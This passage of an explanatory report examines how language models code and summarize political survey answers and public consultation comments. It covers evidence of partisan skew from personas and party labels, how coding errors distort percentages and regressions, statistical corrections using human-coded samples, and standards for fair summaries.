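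But a political role can have a large effect when the text is about politics. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models answer a questionnaire in the role of thousands of invented people, then chose the personas whose answers were furthest to the left and right. On general hate speech, the personas hardly changed overall accuracy, which went from 78.0 to 78.3 percent with Llama 3.1 70B, for instance. The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human coders had labeled hateful. The table gives the share of these posts that two of the models also coded as hateful.

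| Group under attack | Llama 3.1 70B, left persona | Llama 3.1 70B, right persona | Qwen2.5 32B, left persona | Qwen2.5 32B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% | 54% | 37% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% | 50% | 44% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% | 48% | 35% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% | 44% | 50% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% | 45% | 51% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% | 43% | 51% |

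Both models were better at recognizing attacks on the persona's own side. If a website had 1,000 hateful posts about each party, Llama with a left persona would flag about 650 against Democrats and 560 against Republicans. With a right persona, it would flag about 490 and 680. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B instead flagged more attacks on every group when given a left persona.

Giving a model a political viewpoint can therefore cause partisan skew, even when overall accuracy barely changes. But the personas were extreme, and few agencies would tell a model to code comments as a committed partisan. On the political posts, Civelli and colleagues also compared the personas with each other, not with the model's ordinary behavior. Those posts were all hateful, so the test measured recall and couldn't detect false positives. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *The Impact of Persona-based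 Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that personas had minimal impact, but it tested one model, on hateful images instead of attacks on political groups.

### Accuracy on text from each side

To test directly for partisan skew, researchers would take free-text responses from people whose party is known, have humans code them blind, and compare the model's recall and false-positive rate between parties. No published study appears to have done this with survey answers or consultation comments. The closest tests use social media posts or compare groups other than parties.

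Several studies concern stance, meaning whether a text supports or opposes something. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested seven models with four kinds of prompt on three collections of political texts. Accuracy differed significantly between collections but was similar across models and prompts. It was lower when the target of a statement was unclear. The collections differ in many ways besides their politics, so the difference in accuracy between them can't show that the models read one side less accurately.

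*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports that language models showed larger biases on controversial subjects, including legal abortion, the feminist movement, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Strongly positive or negative emotion in a text also affected how the models classified its stance. This could matter for consultations in which one side writes more angrily, but the study measured bias by a text's subject and tone, not by its author's party.

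The same limit applies to *PolitiSky24* (2025), a collection of Bluesky posts labeled with each user's stance on Trump and Kamala Harris. The best model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3, was right 81.2 percent of the time, with a macro F1 of 0.66 for Trump and 0.73 for Harris. The Trump score covers both his supporters and his opponents, so it could be lower because the model misreads either group or because people write about Trump less clearly.

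Kotte's test of abortion posts shows how much a political total can change. Of the 280 posts, 67.5 percent were against abortion, 16.4 percent were in favor, and 16.1 percent took neither side. The three models coded them with four prompts: a plain one, one that stressed safety and avoiding harm, one that described the model as a text-sorting function, and one that asked the model to reason first. The table gives the share of posts each model coded as against abortion.

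| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Text-sorting function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reason first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

Every figure is at least 13 points too low. Zephyr's codes would make a collection in which two-thirds of the posts opposed abortion look fairly evenly divided. All three models assigned the neutral code too often, which Kotte calls neutrality bias.

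These totals could reflect a bias against abortion opponents, but equal treatment of both sides could also produce them. Suppose a model recognizes 65 percent of the posts on each side and codes the rest as neutral. Its totals would then be 43.9 percent against, the same as Mistral and Qwen2.5 produced with the plain prompt, and 10.7 percent in favor. The model would miss more posts from opponents only because there are more of them. Separate recall figures for supporters and opponents would show whether the model recognizes one side's posts less often, but Kotte reports only the total for opponents. The test also covers only one subject and three models with 7 billion parameters, and Kotte warns that larger commercial models may behave differently.

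Researchers already use models to judge political text. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, studied 7,500 conversations in which AI assistants answered political questions. Two models from different developers scored every answer, and Timoneda validated their scores against human coding. Using models from two developers makes the scores less likely to depend on one company's choices. But overall agreement with people can't show whether the models scored liberal and conservative answers equally accurately, just as it can't in a consultation. An assistant's answers are also probably easier to read than comments full of slang and sarcasm.

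### Errors that depend on who is speaking

The most thorough evidence that coding errors can depend on the speaker comes from interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) studied what parents in both groups wanted for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. Their 2023 preprint of the same title describes tests of GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 on 19 of the codes. Each model received detailed definitions and four worked examples per code.

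For each code, the researchers subtracted the human code from the model's and checked whether the errors were related to facts about the person interviewed:

$$e_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1i} + \beta_2 x_{2i} + \dots + u_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the error, the $x$ terms are characteristics such as refugee status, gender and education, and $u_i$ is everything else that affects the error. If errors are unrelated to who is speaking, all the coefficients except $\beta_0$ should be close to zero. An F-test checks them together. All three language models failed this test on many of the codes, while simpler models that the team had trained on the sociologists' codes failed on only one of the 19. The simpler models were also more accurate, with an average F1 of 0.54 compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5.

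The errors changed some of the findings. In the sociologists' codes, low educational ambitions were more common among refugees than among hosts, but GPT-3.5's codes showed no such difference. GPT-3.5's codes also suggested that parents had lower educational ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' codes did not support. The models overused most codes, some more than others. Secular hopes for a child appeared 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' codes and about three times as often in GPT-3.5's. On a subject that divides religious and secular people, an error of that size would change the main result.

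The models were already old when the journal version came out in 2025, although that version also covers Llama 3. They worked from machine translations of interviews with people who rarely appear in training data. American partisans appear there often, so their comments may cause fewer errors of this kind. The same method still applies, since anyone with human codes and respondents' party affiliations can add party to the equation and test whether its coefficient is zero.

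### What happens when the text names a party

Party names are the only possible cause of skew that researchers have tested in a controlled experiment on both people and models. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) tested people in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed anything that revealed the party. They then randomly assigned each statement one of four party names or no name. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for …". Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

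The coders rated statements more positively when they carried the Green label and more negatively when they carried the label of the far-right Freedom Party. The labels of the center-left Social Democrats and center-right People's Party made no difference. The paper's abstract reverses the Freedom Party result, but a later reanalysis of the data shows a clear shift toward negative codes. Coders seemed to rely on the label mostly when a statement was ambiguous.

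Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model coded all 200 statements with every label and without one, ten times over, under the instructions that the human coders had received. These were the average changes compared with the same statements without a label:

| Party label | Change in positive codes | Change in negative codes |
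|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The People's Party label also made the models' codes somewhat more negative. The labels of the two centrist parties therefore affected the models' coding, though they hadn't affected the human coders'.

The models reacted about twice as strongly to the Green label as the human coders did in a like-for-like comparison. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers 2024, preprint) uses the same statistical model for both groups and finds that the label raised the chance of a positive code by 45.6 percentage points for the models and 22 for people. The 45.6 figure is much higher than the 13.9 in the table because it describes a statement of average slant, which the models would usually have coded as neutral. The paper's coefficients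 imply that the chance of a positive code for such a statement rose from about 14 to 60 percent. The 13.9 average also includes statements so plainly for or against immigration that no label could change their code.

The models were also more one-sided than people. With the Social Democrats' label, GPT-4o changed 18 percent of its neutral codes to positive and none to negative, while people changed similar shares in each direction. GPT-4o's alpha with the human coders was 0.68 on statements with the Social Democrats' label and 0.37 on those with the Freedom Party's. The statements were the same apart from the labels, so the difference must come mainly from the labels.

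Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the bias, and left-leaning labels made the codes even more positive than they had without the instruction. The subject of the statements mattered more than the instruction. When the models coded another 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them on less divisive issues, they treated all four parties much the same. This suggests that a label has the most influence when a model strongly associates the party with a position.

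Using a party's name to interpret a statement is sometimes reasonable. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could mean helping them or removing them. Knowing the speaker's party makes one reading more likely, and an expert would use that information too. The risk of error is greater for people who disagree with their own party. Suppose a commenter on the gun law writes, "I'm a Republican and a hunter, and this law is reasonable." If the word "Republican" makes the model more likely to code the comment as "oppose", the coding will miss some of the party's dissenters and make the parties look further apart than they are.

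Models' exaggerated ideas about the parties could make this worse. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' predictions of how Democrats and Republicans answer questions about morality with their real answers. The models exaggerated the gap between the parties more than people did when making the same predictions. Nonpolitical cues also affect coding. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), cues about prestige moved models' codes by 12 to 13 points, close to the average effect of the Green label.

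### Other possible causes

Training data is an obvious possible cause of uneven coding errors. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ceron and colleagues, which found that most of the political content in models' training data leaned left. But the data may still include enough text from the less represented side for a model to interpret it well. The same paper cites work by Lerner and Yvon, who found that models translated European Parliament speeches better when they came from the traditional parties of left and right than from the radical left, the far right or the Greens. If coding follows the same pattern, errors would fall more heavily on people outside the mainstream on both sides, not on conservatives in general. Translation is a different task, though, and nobody seems to have tested this for coding.

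There is better evidence that training text can affect how models judge hateful content. According to Civelli and colleagues, Feng et al. (2023) found that models picked up political leanings from their training text and then treated identity groups unequally when judging text about them. Whether training text also makes models misread what conservatives or liberals write is a separate question.

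Unfamiliar slang and symbols cause errors on the left as well as the right. In PolitiSky24, the model made some mistakes because it didn't recognize Democratic signals, such as a blue heart and a wave for a "blue wave" of election victories. Haman's test showed that irony causes errors too. No one has measured whether either problem affects one party more. The answer probably changes with the subject and the year, because people invent new slang faster than companies train new models.

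A codebook can favor one side even if the model applies it perfectly. If the codebook for the gun law listed five detailed reasons for support but only "distrust of government" for opposition, supporters' reasons would get precise codes, while an opponent's worry about rural police response times would be coded as "other" or, worse, as distrust. Wording could also favor one side. If a category uses the phrase "common-sense gun safety", a model may match it more easily to comments that use the phrase too. A researcher could test this by coding the same comments with two codebooks, each written in one side's language. No one seems to have run this experiment, although it would be cheap.

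Safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output, might make them treat some political opinions as offensive. In a consultation on immigration or trans rights, a code such as "abusive, exclude from analysis" could then remove more comments from one side. Models can differ widely on such judgments. In Kotte's results, Zephyr missed 72.9 percent of the offensive posts in one test, while Mistral wrongly coded 60.4 percent of harmless posts as hate speech in another. Adding safety language to the prompt made the abortion totals worse for Zephyr and Mistral but slightly better for Qwen2.5.

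These results don't isolate the effect of safety training. The three models differ in their original training text and in many other ways, as Kotte acknowledges, and a sentence about safety in a prompt isn't the same as safety training. A proper experiment would compare one model before and after safety training, using comments from both political sides.

Length is the last candidate. In the German-language survey that Bruns describes, stance codes from models corresponded well with the same people's tick-box answers, but the researcher warned that they might favor people who wrote long, expressive answers over those who wrote a few words. Longer comments also give a model more chances to add a wrong code. If each sentence has a 0.5 percent chance of triggering a certain code by mistake, the chance for a comment of $k$ sentences is

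$$F = 1 - (1 - 0.005)^k$$

That is 9.5 percent for a comment of 20 sentences and 13.5 percent for one of 29, which is 45 percent longer. The Trace found a difference in length of that size between comments from opponents and supporters of bump-stock regulation. The calculation is only an illustration, because models read a comment as a whole. Longer comments also contain more real arguments, so more codes on one side are not evidence of skew unless human coders have checked them.

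### How human coders compare

Human coders aren't neutral either. Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite a review by Webb Williams and colleagues (2023), which found that partisanship and gender can affect how people code text. These effects don't reliably carry over between settings. For instance, gender differences among American coders didn't appear among Dutch ones.

A project with several human coders can balance their politics, for example by having a Democrat and a Republican code the same comments and examining where the two coders disagree. Using two models is a weaker safeguard. All four models in the Austrian experiment reacted to the Green and Freedom Party labels in the same direction, so a majority vote among them would have kept the bias.

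The Austrian experiment is also the only one of these studies to compare people and models on the same political texts while varying only the party. Its results favor the human coders, at least on immigration. But it had only ten human coders, covered one country and used no model released after mid-2024. Newer models might depend less on party names because they follow codebooks better, or more because they know more about each party.

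There is even less evidence for responses from ordinary people, since the UK trials didn't compare accuracy by political views. Hudde and Taflinger's survey about dating across party lines would be a good place to start, because they already have human and model codes for the same answers and the question depends on each respondent's party. Comparing the errors for Democrats and Republicans would show whether the models had a partisan skew on this subject, and whether the student coders had one too.

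## How coding errors change results, and how to correct them

Survey and consultation reports usually present percentages, differences between groups, or regressions rather than individual codes. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic, such as party, while holding others, such as age, constant. The same coding errors can affect each of these results differently.

### Random errors and errors related to the respondent

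Suppose a model gives the wrong code to 15 percent of responses at random, regardless of who wrote them. If 30 percent of respondents oppose a law, the model correctly codes 85 percent of them as opponents but also miscodes 15 percent of everyone else as opponents, so it reports 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 70 = 36 percent opposition. The total is too high because there are more non-opponents to miscode than opponents. Such errors push every percentage toward 50, and they distort rare views the most. A view that 5 percent of people hold would appear to have 18.5 percent support, and coding more responses wouldn't correct this bias.

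Random coding errors shrink the measured gap between groups. Errors related to party can shrink the gap, enlarge it or create a false one, as in the previous section's example of concern about police enforcement.

Errors that vary with age or education can also distort a comparison between parties. Suppose 30 percent of people in every party and age group worry about how police would enforce the law. The model detects 90 percent of these concerns among people under 50 but only 70 percent among older people, and never reports the concern when it is absent. It therefore reports the concern for 27 percent of younger and 21 percent of older respondents. If 40 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans are 50 or older, the reported shares are 24.6 and 23.4 percent. A regression that includes age would remove this false party gap, but it would still wrongly show that older people worry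 less about enforcement.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated how coding errors affect a regression. They invented 10,000 patient records and asked whether a new drug made a side effect more likely than an older one did. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0, which means the new drug multiplied the odds of the side effect by about 2.7. Three simulated coders then read the records.

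| Errors by the simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 15% of all records wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate coder came closest to the true effect. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more dangerous. Similarly, a model that codes political opinions with 94 percent accuracy could understate or overstate the difference between two parties just as badly.

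### What happened to demographic patterns in Soria's study

In *High Agreement, Different Stories*, released in June 2026, Soria looked for such effects in real survey answers. Eight language models coded 3,200 responses from a University of California, Berkeley study of people's social networks, making more than 19,000 coding decisions in total. Soria compared these decisions with a consensus among human coders.

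The models agreed with the human consensus on 82 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the category. But even the best model matched all the human codes for fewer than 60 percent of responses. Each response required about six decisions, and a coder who is right 92 percent of the time on each of six independent decisions gets all six right only 0.92⁶ = 61 percent of the time.

Most of the distortion came from the models adding codes. They assigned 67 percent more codes per response than human coders did, and the excess was largest for codes that required interpretation. The models also agreed less with human coders on responses from some demographic groups. Soria found that the length, clarity and unusualness of the responses explained only part of this difference.

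The human and model lists ranked the most common categories in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean an identical order). Comparisons between groups were less reliable. The best models matched the human codes on the direction of about 80 percent of demographic patterns, such as whether women mention a theme more often than men. Guessing would match 50 percent, so the models preserved a lot of information, but they reversed about one pattern in five. Some of those differences may have been too small to report.

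The models did best on concrete questions, such as why people moved or how they made friends. Answers about divisive policies often need more interpretation, so the models may do somewhat worse on political text than they did here.

### How the choice of model changes the findings

If different models make different errors, two researchers can analyze the same responses and reach opposite conclusions. Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu tested this with the 14 recoded studies mentioned earlier. Yang (2025) reported that the new codes produced highly variable estimates and often altered the original conclusions. According to a set of reading notes, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, the sign or the statistical significance of the result changed in 37 percent of cases. That percentage includes results that only gained or lost statistical significance. The original codes may also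 contain errors, so some of the changed conclusions may be correct.

Yang and Wang examined two other studies in more detail, using eight models at temperature zero. One was a randomized trial of a reading program with 5,494 American schoolchildren. The program's estimated effect on the children's writing about social studies was 0.44 using human graders' scores, but ranged from 0.19 (Olmo 3 7B) to 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) using the models' scores. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human estimate, although gpt-oss-120b's scores correlated best with the human scores.

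The other was a study of economic news on Russian state television. The original study found that the channel mentioned Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad. The models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b reproduced this finding. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result, that the channel was more likely to blame officials for bad news than to credit them with good news. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b disagreed on half of the news items. Coders had to judge whether a report implied that officials were responsible, and the original coders were crowd workers, so it isn't certain which result is right.

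The largest test is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. "Hacking" here has nothing to do with computer security. It is a play on "p-hacking", the practice of trying many analyses until one gives a significant result. The team took 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, including answers to open questions in the British Election Study, and had 18 models code the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and checked whether the models' codes led to the same conclusion as the human codes. These are the results for the best model and one of the smallest:

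| Type of wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the human codes show none | 26% | 26% |
| Misses a difference that the human codes show | 32% | 59% |
| Finds a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three rows, so that cases with and without a real difference count equally. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes than the small model, but it was just as likely to find a difference that wasn't there. Even when it correctly found a difference, its estimate of how large the difference was missed by 41 percent on average.

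High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where the error rate approached 70 percent. Part of the 31 percent therefore reflects borderline findings that might also have changed if human coders had coded a few items differently. But wrong conclusions were still common well away from the threshold.

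A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get one by trying different models and prompts. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a statistically significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, this happened for 70 percent. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and reporting every combination tried.

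Carlson and Burbano (2025), in *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research*, found that changes in the prompt can significantly affect later analyses. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, however, how detailed a prompt was and whether it included examples explained almost none of the difference between right and wrong conclusions. These findings can both be true, because rewording a prompt can change a result without making it more likely to be correct.

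Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also found that the choice of model could reverse the sign of a regression estimate. But they object to some comparisons with human coding. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) found that codes from most language models varied more over several months than those of crowd workers, though the study compared several models with a single pool of workers. A fair comparison with switching models would require hiring a new team of coders each month, and nobody knows how much the results would vary if researchers did that.

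Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models should make fewer errors, but they can still disagree enough to change a result. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) used three frontier models to score how exposed the tasks in different jobs are to AI. One estimate was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but not significant with another's. Scoring exposure has no observable right answer, so it probably leaves more room for disagreement than coding whether a comment supports a law.

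### Correcting a percentage with a random human-coded sample

Agreement among models can't show that an estimate is right, since the models may share the same errors. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, conclude that valid estimates of this kind require more than the model's output. Researchers usually have people carefully code a random sample of the responses, use it to estimate how far the model's total is off, and adjust the total by that amount.

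Suppose a model codes 10,000 responses and finds that 24 percent oppose a law. People then code a random 500 of them and find 30 percent opposed, while the model's codes for the same 500 give 24.4 percent. The model is 5.6 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is

$$24 + (30 - 24.4) = 29.6 \text{ percent}$$

In general, if $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's code for response $i$ (1 for opposed, 0 for not) and $Y_i$ the human code, the estimate is

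$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

with $N$ responses in all and $n$ in the sample. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

It may seem simpler to report the 30 percent from the human codes and ignore the model. But the model's codes make the estimate more precise. Suppose the model missed 34 of the 150 opponents in the sample and wrongly added 6 other people. The human codes alone have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, while the differences between human and model codes have a variance of only 0.08 − 0.056² = 0.077, because most of them are zero. The 95 percent margins of error are

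$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.21}{500}} = 4.0 \text{ points} \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.077}{500}} = 2.4 \text{ points}$$

if the 10,000 responses are the whole collection. People would have to code nearly 1,400 responses to get the smaller margin without the model.

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues also introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to each response, so that researchers can use the corrected values in a regression. Each response gets the value

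$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if people coded the response and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of being in the sample. That chance is 1 in 20 here, so every error in the sample stands for 20 in the collection. An opponent whom the model missed gets a value of 20, and a person whom it wrongly added gets −19. These values make no sense for individuals, but they give the right total: 2,400 + 20 × (34 − 6) = 2,960, or 29.6 percent.

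Baumann and colleagues explain that this method gives valid results however biased the model is, as long as every response has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Researchers can therefore sample some groups more heavily than others. But both methods treat the human codes as correct. If the human coders see the model's codes first and leave some of its mistakes in place, the correction will be too small.

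### Why each political side needs its own correction

Suppose the 10,000 responses come from 5,000 Democrats and 5,000 Republicans, and the human-coded sample has 250 from each party. The totals are the same as before, but the model makes most of its mistakes on Republicans' responses.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all responses | 14.0% | 34.0% | 20.0 points |
| Model, sample | 14.4% | 34.4% | 20.0 points |
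| Human coders, sample | 16.0% | 44.0% | 28.0 points |
| Overall correction of 5.6 points | 19.6% | 39.6% | 20.0 points |
| Separate correction for each party | 15.6% | 43.6% | 28.0 points |

The overall correction gets the total right, at 29.6 percent, but it adds the same amount to both parties' figures, so the gap between them stays the same. It also makes the Democratic figure less accurate, moving it from slightly too low to clearly too high. Only correcting each party separately gives the right gap of 28 points.

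Separate corrections are less precise because each one rests on half the sample. If the model missed 6 Democratic opponents and wrongly added 2 people, and missed 28 Republican opponents and added 4, the margins of error are 2.2 points for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans. The margin for the gap combines the two:

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 4.3^2} = 4.8 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error for the gap is twice the margin for the overall percentage. To estimate the gap as precisely as the overall percentage, people would have to code about 2,000 responses instead of 500.

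The problem is worse when one side is small. If only a tenth of the respondents were Republicans, a random sample of 500 would include about 50 of them, and the margin of error for Republicans would be almost 10 points. It is better to sample each party separately, but this isn't possible in most public consultations because commenters don't state their party.

A regression on the values from design-based supervised learning makes these adjustments automatically, though the margins of error still widen. It uses each response's own error, so errors related to party, age or education are attributed to the right groups.

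### When the correction is worth its cost

The correction gives a smaller margin of error than human codes alone only if the differences between human and model codes vary less than the human codes themselves. If the model misses about as many people who hold a view as it wrongly adds, it has to agree with the human coders on more than about 79 percent of responses for a view that 30 percent of people hold, and on more than about 95 percent for a view that 5 percent hold. A model can therefore help a lot in measuring the main positions in a consultation but add almost nothing when measuring a minority position.

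Baumann and colleagues tested these methods on their 37 tasks. When they mixed human and model codes without a correction, they found false differences 30 to 38 percent of the time. Correction greatly reduced that rate, but it also made them miss or reverse real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, they did best by ignoring the models and using 1,000 human codes, which lowered the overall risk of error to about 20 percent. One likely reason is that the models did poorly on many tasks, so their codes added more noise than information.

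In this result, missing a real difference counts as much as finding a false one. For an official, a wide margin of error that shows the evidence is inconclusive may be far better than a precise but wrong number. Yang concludes that design-based supervised learning needs about 600 to 1,000 or more human codes to be worthwhile. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that combining several downloadable models before applying the correction recovered much of the lost precision. They caution that a combination can give stable but biased results, so it doesn't replace the human sample.

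### When there is no single correct code

The corrections assume that every response has one right code and that careful coders can find it. Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models tend to disagree on the same texts. For texts that reasonable people can read in more than one way, they propose calculating the lowest and highest results that the possible readings allow, rather than choosing a code for each text.

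Suppose that 240 of 1,000 comments clearly oppose a law, 660 clearly don't, and 100 are ambiguous. If none of the ambiguous comments count as opposition, the share is 24 percent, and if all of them do, it is 34 percent. The general formula is

$$\frac{C}{N} \;\le\; \text{share opposed} \;\le\; \frac{C + A}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of comments that clearly oppose the law, $A$ the number of ambiguous ones and $N$ the total. Unlike a margin of error, this range doesn't get narrower as more people comment, and the middle of it isn't a best guess.

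The extremes, in which all 100 comments fall the same way, can occur when the ambiguity comes from the codebook. In the gun example, one rule about whether "let each county decide" counts as opposition would move all 50 local-control comments at once, making opposition either 33 or 38 percent.

Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If opposition lies between 14 and 20 percent among Democrats and between 38 and 48 percent among Republicans, the gap could be from 38 − 20 = 18 points to 48 − 14 = 34 points.

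Nakamura and colleagues estimate the share of ambiguous texts without having people read the whole collection. They use disagreement among several models as a first guess and correct it with a random sample that people review. Suppose the models disagree on 8 percent of all texts and 7 percent of the sample, and reviewers find 10 percent of the sample ambiguous. The estimate is then 8 + (10 − 7) = 11 percent. Reviewers should mark a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing ambiguous texts can make the range too narrow, while marking too many only widens it.

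The team tried the method on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to see which countries describe climate change as a security issue. Reviewers read 200 passages and found 24 ambiguous. One called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not refer to the Security Council, which the definition also required. Design-based supervised learning gave fairly precise estimates of the differences between groups of countries. The bounds were much wider, and some defensible readings of the ambiguous passages reversed the sign of an estimate.

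Egami and colleagues handle disagreement among human coders another way: they repeatedly pick one human code at random for each text, redo the analysis each time, and combine the results. Nakamura and colleagues argue that this works when a right answer exists but coders are unsure of it. When there is no single right answer, the result depends on how many coders happened to prefer each reading.

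Both corrections need a correct human code for every response in the sample. The bounds don't need one for ambiguous responses, but people still have to decide which responses are ambiguous and code the clear ones correctly. Sarcastic praise for a gun law usually has a right code, so a human-coded sample can correct for a model that codes it as support. But the comment about letting each county decide has no right code until someone writes a rule for it, and until then it is more accurate to report a range.

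## Whose opinions summaries leave out

A report can get every percentage right and still leave people out, because someone has to decide which positions to describe and at what length. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) points out that summarizing always involves selecting views and grouping similar ones. Civil servants who summarize consultations by hand do this too, and probably also lose information.

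### Where a rare view can drop out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The 1,000 invented gun comments would fit into the largest current windows, but the nearly 388,000 comments that ATF received on its gun-dealer rule would not. When the comments don't fit, a program has to divide the text or select from it.

The usual way to divide a large set of comments is to summarize it in batches and then summarize the summaries. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 comments favor local control. A program shuffles the comments into 20 batches of 50, and the model's summary of each batch includes any view that at least three people express. A batch contains an average of 2.5 comments in favor of local control, but the number varies by chance, so about nine of the 20 summaries would mention it. If the model then keeps the points that appear in at least half of the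 summaries, local control disappears. Both rules are hypothetical, but each looks reasonable. Batch summaries also tend to lose the counts. "Some commenters wanted counties to decide" could refer to three people or 20, and the model doesn't have the number when it combines the summaries.

Retrieval selects text instead of dividing it. A program converts each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the comments closest to a query. If an official asks for the 100 comments closest to "reasons to oppose the law" and the 100 closest to "reasons to support the law", comments about counties may be in neither set. Copies of one form letter could also fill most of a set.

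Even when all the comments fit in a model's input, the model may give less weight to some parts of the text, and a short summary still has to leave out most of the material. The model may also favor certain kinds of argument. When Spangher and colleagues had models write feedback on proposed regulations, 60 percent of the models' claims were procedural, compared with 16 percent of the claims in human comments. Only 0.8 percent of the models' claims drew on personal experience. The researchers warn that an agency would learn little new from a summarizing tool with the same tendency. But they tested models on writing comments, not on summarizing them.

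### Rival standards of fair coverage

Whether an omission is unfair depends on what the summary owes each position. Three standards give very different results for a 300-word summary of the gun comments:

| Standard | Support (620 people) | Oppose (330) | Local control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional space | 186 words | 99 words | 15 words |
| Equal space per position | 100 words | 100 words | 100 words |
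| A guaranteed mention for positions above 10% | Mention | Mention | No claim |

Proportional space shows how common each view is, but 15 words leave no room for the reasons behind a minority position. Equal space lets the reader understand all three positions, but it suggests that a third of the commenters wanted local control unless the summary also gives the counts. The shares also depend on how the writer divides the positions. Opponents would get five shares if each of their five main reasons counted as a separate position. A guaranteed mention keeps the summary from omitting any position with enough supporters, but somebody has to choose how many is enough, and in US rulemaking even a single comment may require an answer.

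Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, turned the proportional standard into a measure that later studies adopted. If $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of the original text and $s_k$ its share of the summary, the summary is fair when

$$s_k \ge 0.8 \times p_k \quad \text{for every group } k$$

At least 4 percent of the summary, or 12 words, would therefore have to cover local control. "Some commenters wanted each county to decide for itself" fails because it has only nine words, while "Fifty commenters, or 5 percent, wanted each county to decide for itself" has 12 and passes.

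By this measure, most summaries were unfair. Depending on the model, 79 to 87 percent of summaries failed on tweets from the 2016 US election that were labeled pro-Republican, pro-Democratic or neutral. GPT-4 failed on 80 percent, although its average shortfall per group was only 7 percentage points. Human writers did no better. When the researchers matched words between summaries and Amazon product reviews, 95 percent of human-written summaries failed, compared with 68 percent of GPT-3.5's.

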